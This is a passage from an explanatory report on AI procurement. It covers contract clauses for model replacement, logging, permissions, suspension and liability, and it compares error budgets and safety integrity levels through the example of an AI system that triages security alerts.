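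A test result applies only to the model that was tested. When a supplier replaces a model, the clause requires the supplier to make "reasonable efforts" to let the buyer use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The supplier must also report a change that materially degrades performance or weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it.

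The team could use a stored set of attacks to find out within a day whether the new model closes alerts that the old one sent to analysts. Learning how analysts handle the alerts the new model does send them takes longer. The seeded test described earlier covered 1,030 cases in ten weeks. At that pace, a 30-day window allows about 440 cases, which is too few to tell a 14 percent miss rate from 10 percent, so the team should ask for ten weeks.

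A buyer should also check when its testing tools will be shut down. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its models on November 30, the same day OpenAI planned to shut down its tool for evaluating models.

#### Logs and permissions

For AI agents, the GSA clause requires suppliers to provide a summary of the steps, sources and model choices the system has recorded, in a form that software can retrieve. If the system doesn't record them, the supplier may later develop that capability on a best-effort basis. The clause describes such a summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The security team doesn't need that explanation as long as each closure has a label detailed enough to trace an error.

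The contract should list what the system may do and require the supplier to get written approval before adding to the list. If the company later wants the alert system to disconnect servers as well as close alerts, it should first re-estimate the expected shortfall, even if the model hasn't changed.

#### Stopping, reversing and practicing

According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause lets the government suspend its use of a language model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. The security team could add deadlines, such as one minute to halt the system and one day to reopen every alert it had closed since a given date.

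Permission to stop a system doesn't help if nobody can do its work. The network produces about 550 alerts a day, which take 91 hours to read. A team with only enough analysts for the 10 percent that the AI passes on can read alerts for about nine hours a day. If the AI became faulty, the team would have to keep running it or leave most alerts unread. The cautious version leaves analysts about 27 hours of alerts a day, so the team would keep more analysts. That extra capacity has some value that the net-value table doesn't include.

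The team can use drills to learn how large this problem is before an emergency. The contract should let the buyer switch the system off for several days a year without a penalty. Each day takes about 82 extra hours of analyst time, which costs about $4,900, so four a year cost about $20,000. The team should use those days to decide which alerts to read first if it can't read them all.

#### Liability

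Suppliers resist liability, and the history of the GSA clause shows how much a large buyer can get them to accept. The March draft would have made suppliers pay reasonable decommissioning costs if the government ended a contract because the AI violated certain principles on bias. After industry objected, the June draft added a cap on these costs, written notice and a chance to fix the problem, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. GSA's final version caps the supplier's liability at 25 percent of the affected order.

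On a $100,000 order, that is $25,000, which covers the cost of removing the system. By comparison, the original version would cost the security team $4.35 million a year in missed intrusions.

Suppliers have some good reasons to refuse more. Under the March draft, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have been responsible for an AI provider whose terms it had accepted with a click. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the director of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, says parts of the final text could still keep companies out of government work.

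The supplier of a $100,000 alert system can't insure its customer against a $100 million loss. It controls how often the system closes a real intrusion, but not how far an intruder gets, which depends on how the customer built its network. The contract could therefore require the supplier to refund its fee if the system misses more than 11 percent of 1,030 planted attacks. The accurate version would almost never fail that test, while the original would fail it more than 99 percent of the time. The refund wouldn't cover the customer's losses, but a supplier's refusal to risk its fee would be evidence against its product.

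Buyers can expect to negotiate rights to information more easily than financial protection. ThoughtRiver, which sells contract software, lists audit rights and incident notices among the clauses becoming standard in *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), while accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations are still disputed. If a supplier can't explain how its system works, an article in the National Law Review suggests asking for a higher liability limit or a stronger promise to cover the customer's losses. For security work, buying a different product is often a better response.

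### Published proposals

Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* comes closest to the net-value rule. Its criteria include the system's lifetime cost, liability, and procedures for rolling back the system and handling incidents. It also warns buyers not to rely on accuracy alone. It advises them to ask about precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the system flags). The miss rate is 100 percent minus recall.

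The guide lets each buyer decide how much weight to give the criteria. A buyer who scores bids with weighted points could let a low price make up for a high miss rate. To avoid that, the buyer can make the miss rate and the cap pass-or-fail conditions and score only the bids that pass. Open Contracting Partnership also cautions in *Contract clauses* that even the strictest contract is not a guarantee, and that unrealistic demands about accuracy can cause a negotiation to fail.

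The Beeck Center's article on public value proposes measuring approval speed, wrongful denials, waiting times and the burden on the public. These measures correct a bias in the alert example, where a false alarm costs $10 of analyst time and a miss can cost millions. In a system that looks for benefit fraud, a false alarm can cut off an eligible family's income. The article argues that a system that does this has failed, even if its fraud figures look excellent. The added expected loss has to include both kinds of error and the harm to people outside the agency.

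The widest list comes from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, which held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI after deployment. *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists its six categories as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. NIST set out to organize the open problems, so a buyer can use the categories to check for missing measures but not to choose between two systems. The problems include cost, staff shortages, scattered logs and a lack of reliable data on the right answers, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. Seeded tests address the lack of reliable data.

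European public buyers can already use the EU's model contract clauses for AI. A group of public buyers wrote them for use until the AI Act fully applies, and they largely follow the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement*. The EU has postponed those requirements to December 2027 at the earliest, so the clauses can give buyers similar protection sooner.

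### Error budgets and safety integrity levels

Software engineers at Google popularized the error budget, an agreed amount of failure that a service is allowed. A service with a 99.9 percent uptime target may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. While some of the budget remains, developers can keep releasing new features. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing features and work on reliability.

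The security team could plant 300 attacks a quarter and allow the AI to miss 33. If it misses more, it goes back to closing fewer alerts until the supplier finds the cause. The original version would exceed this limit in about 92 percent of quarters and the accurate version almost never. A system exactly as good as the analysts would also exceed it in about one quarter in four, so one bad result should lead to a second test before anyone blames the supplier.

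The main advantage of an error budget is that everyone agrees on the consequence before a failure happens. But the method assumes that every minute of downtime is about equally bad, while in the alert example one missed intrusion can cost 2,000 times as much as another. An error budget therefore controls the miss rate well but tail risk poorly.

Industrial engineers plan for rare disasters by assigning safety integrity levels, defined in the international standard IEC 61508, to equipment such as emergency shutdown valves. Equipment at level 1 may fail between one time in 100 and one time in 10 when it is needed. Each level is ten times as strict as the one before, so equipment at level 4 must fail less than one time in 10,000. The original alert system misses 14 percent of intrusions, so it would not reach level 1. The accurate version misses 6 percent, which is within the range for level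 1, although the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check the equipment.

The engineers work backward from the harm they can tolerate. Suppose the company accepts one catastrophe per century. It has 100 intrusions a year, and 1 in 100 of those that go undetected becomes catastrophic, so without detection it would have about one catastrophe a year. To stay within its limit, its protection can fail at most 1 percent of the time. The accurate version fails 6 percent of the time, so the company would have a catastrophe about every 17 years.

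No supplier is likely to guarantee 1 percent. But the company could divide its network so that only one missed intruder in six can reach the critical systems, which would reduce 6 percent to 1 percent. This calculation works only if the two protections fail independently. Independence is a safer assumption for valves than for networks, because attackers look for a way through both protections.

### When hours saved is enough

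Hours saved is a sufficient measure when errors are minor, visible and reversible. The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services bought a chatbot that cut the time to create a support ticket from 20 minutes to one, an example that Open Contracting Partnership praises. A wrong ticket wastes a few minutes, the person handling it will probably notice, and someone can write another.

All three conditions have to hold. A small billing error is easy to refund, but if customers don't notice it, the system can repeat it 10,000 times. A payment to the wrong account may be noticed within the hour and still be unrecoverable. When a tool meets only two of the conditions, the buyer should measure or limit the risk from the missing one, for instance by sampling bills or delaying large payments for a day.

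Governments are often too cautious about AI. The OECD finds that they tend to treat most AI projects as high-risk and impose requirements that discourage staff from trying anything. The Australian Treasury estimated that a license for an AI office assistant would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week of a mid-level employee's time for more valuable work. An agency that spends months assessing such a tool has probably already lost more than the tool's mistakes would have cost, as long as the tool isn't used for high-stakes work such as writing medical records.
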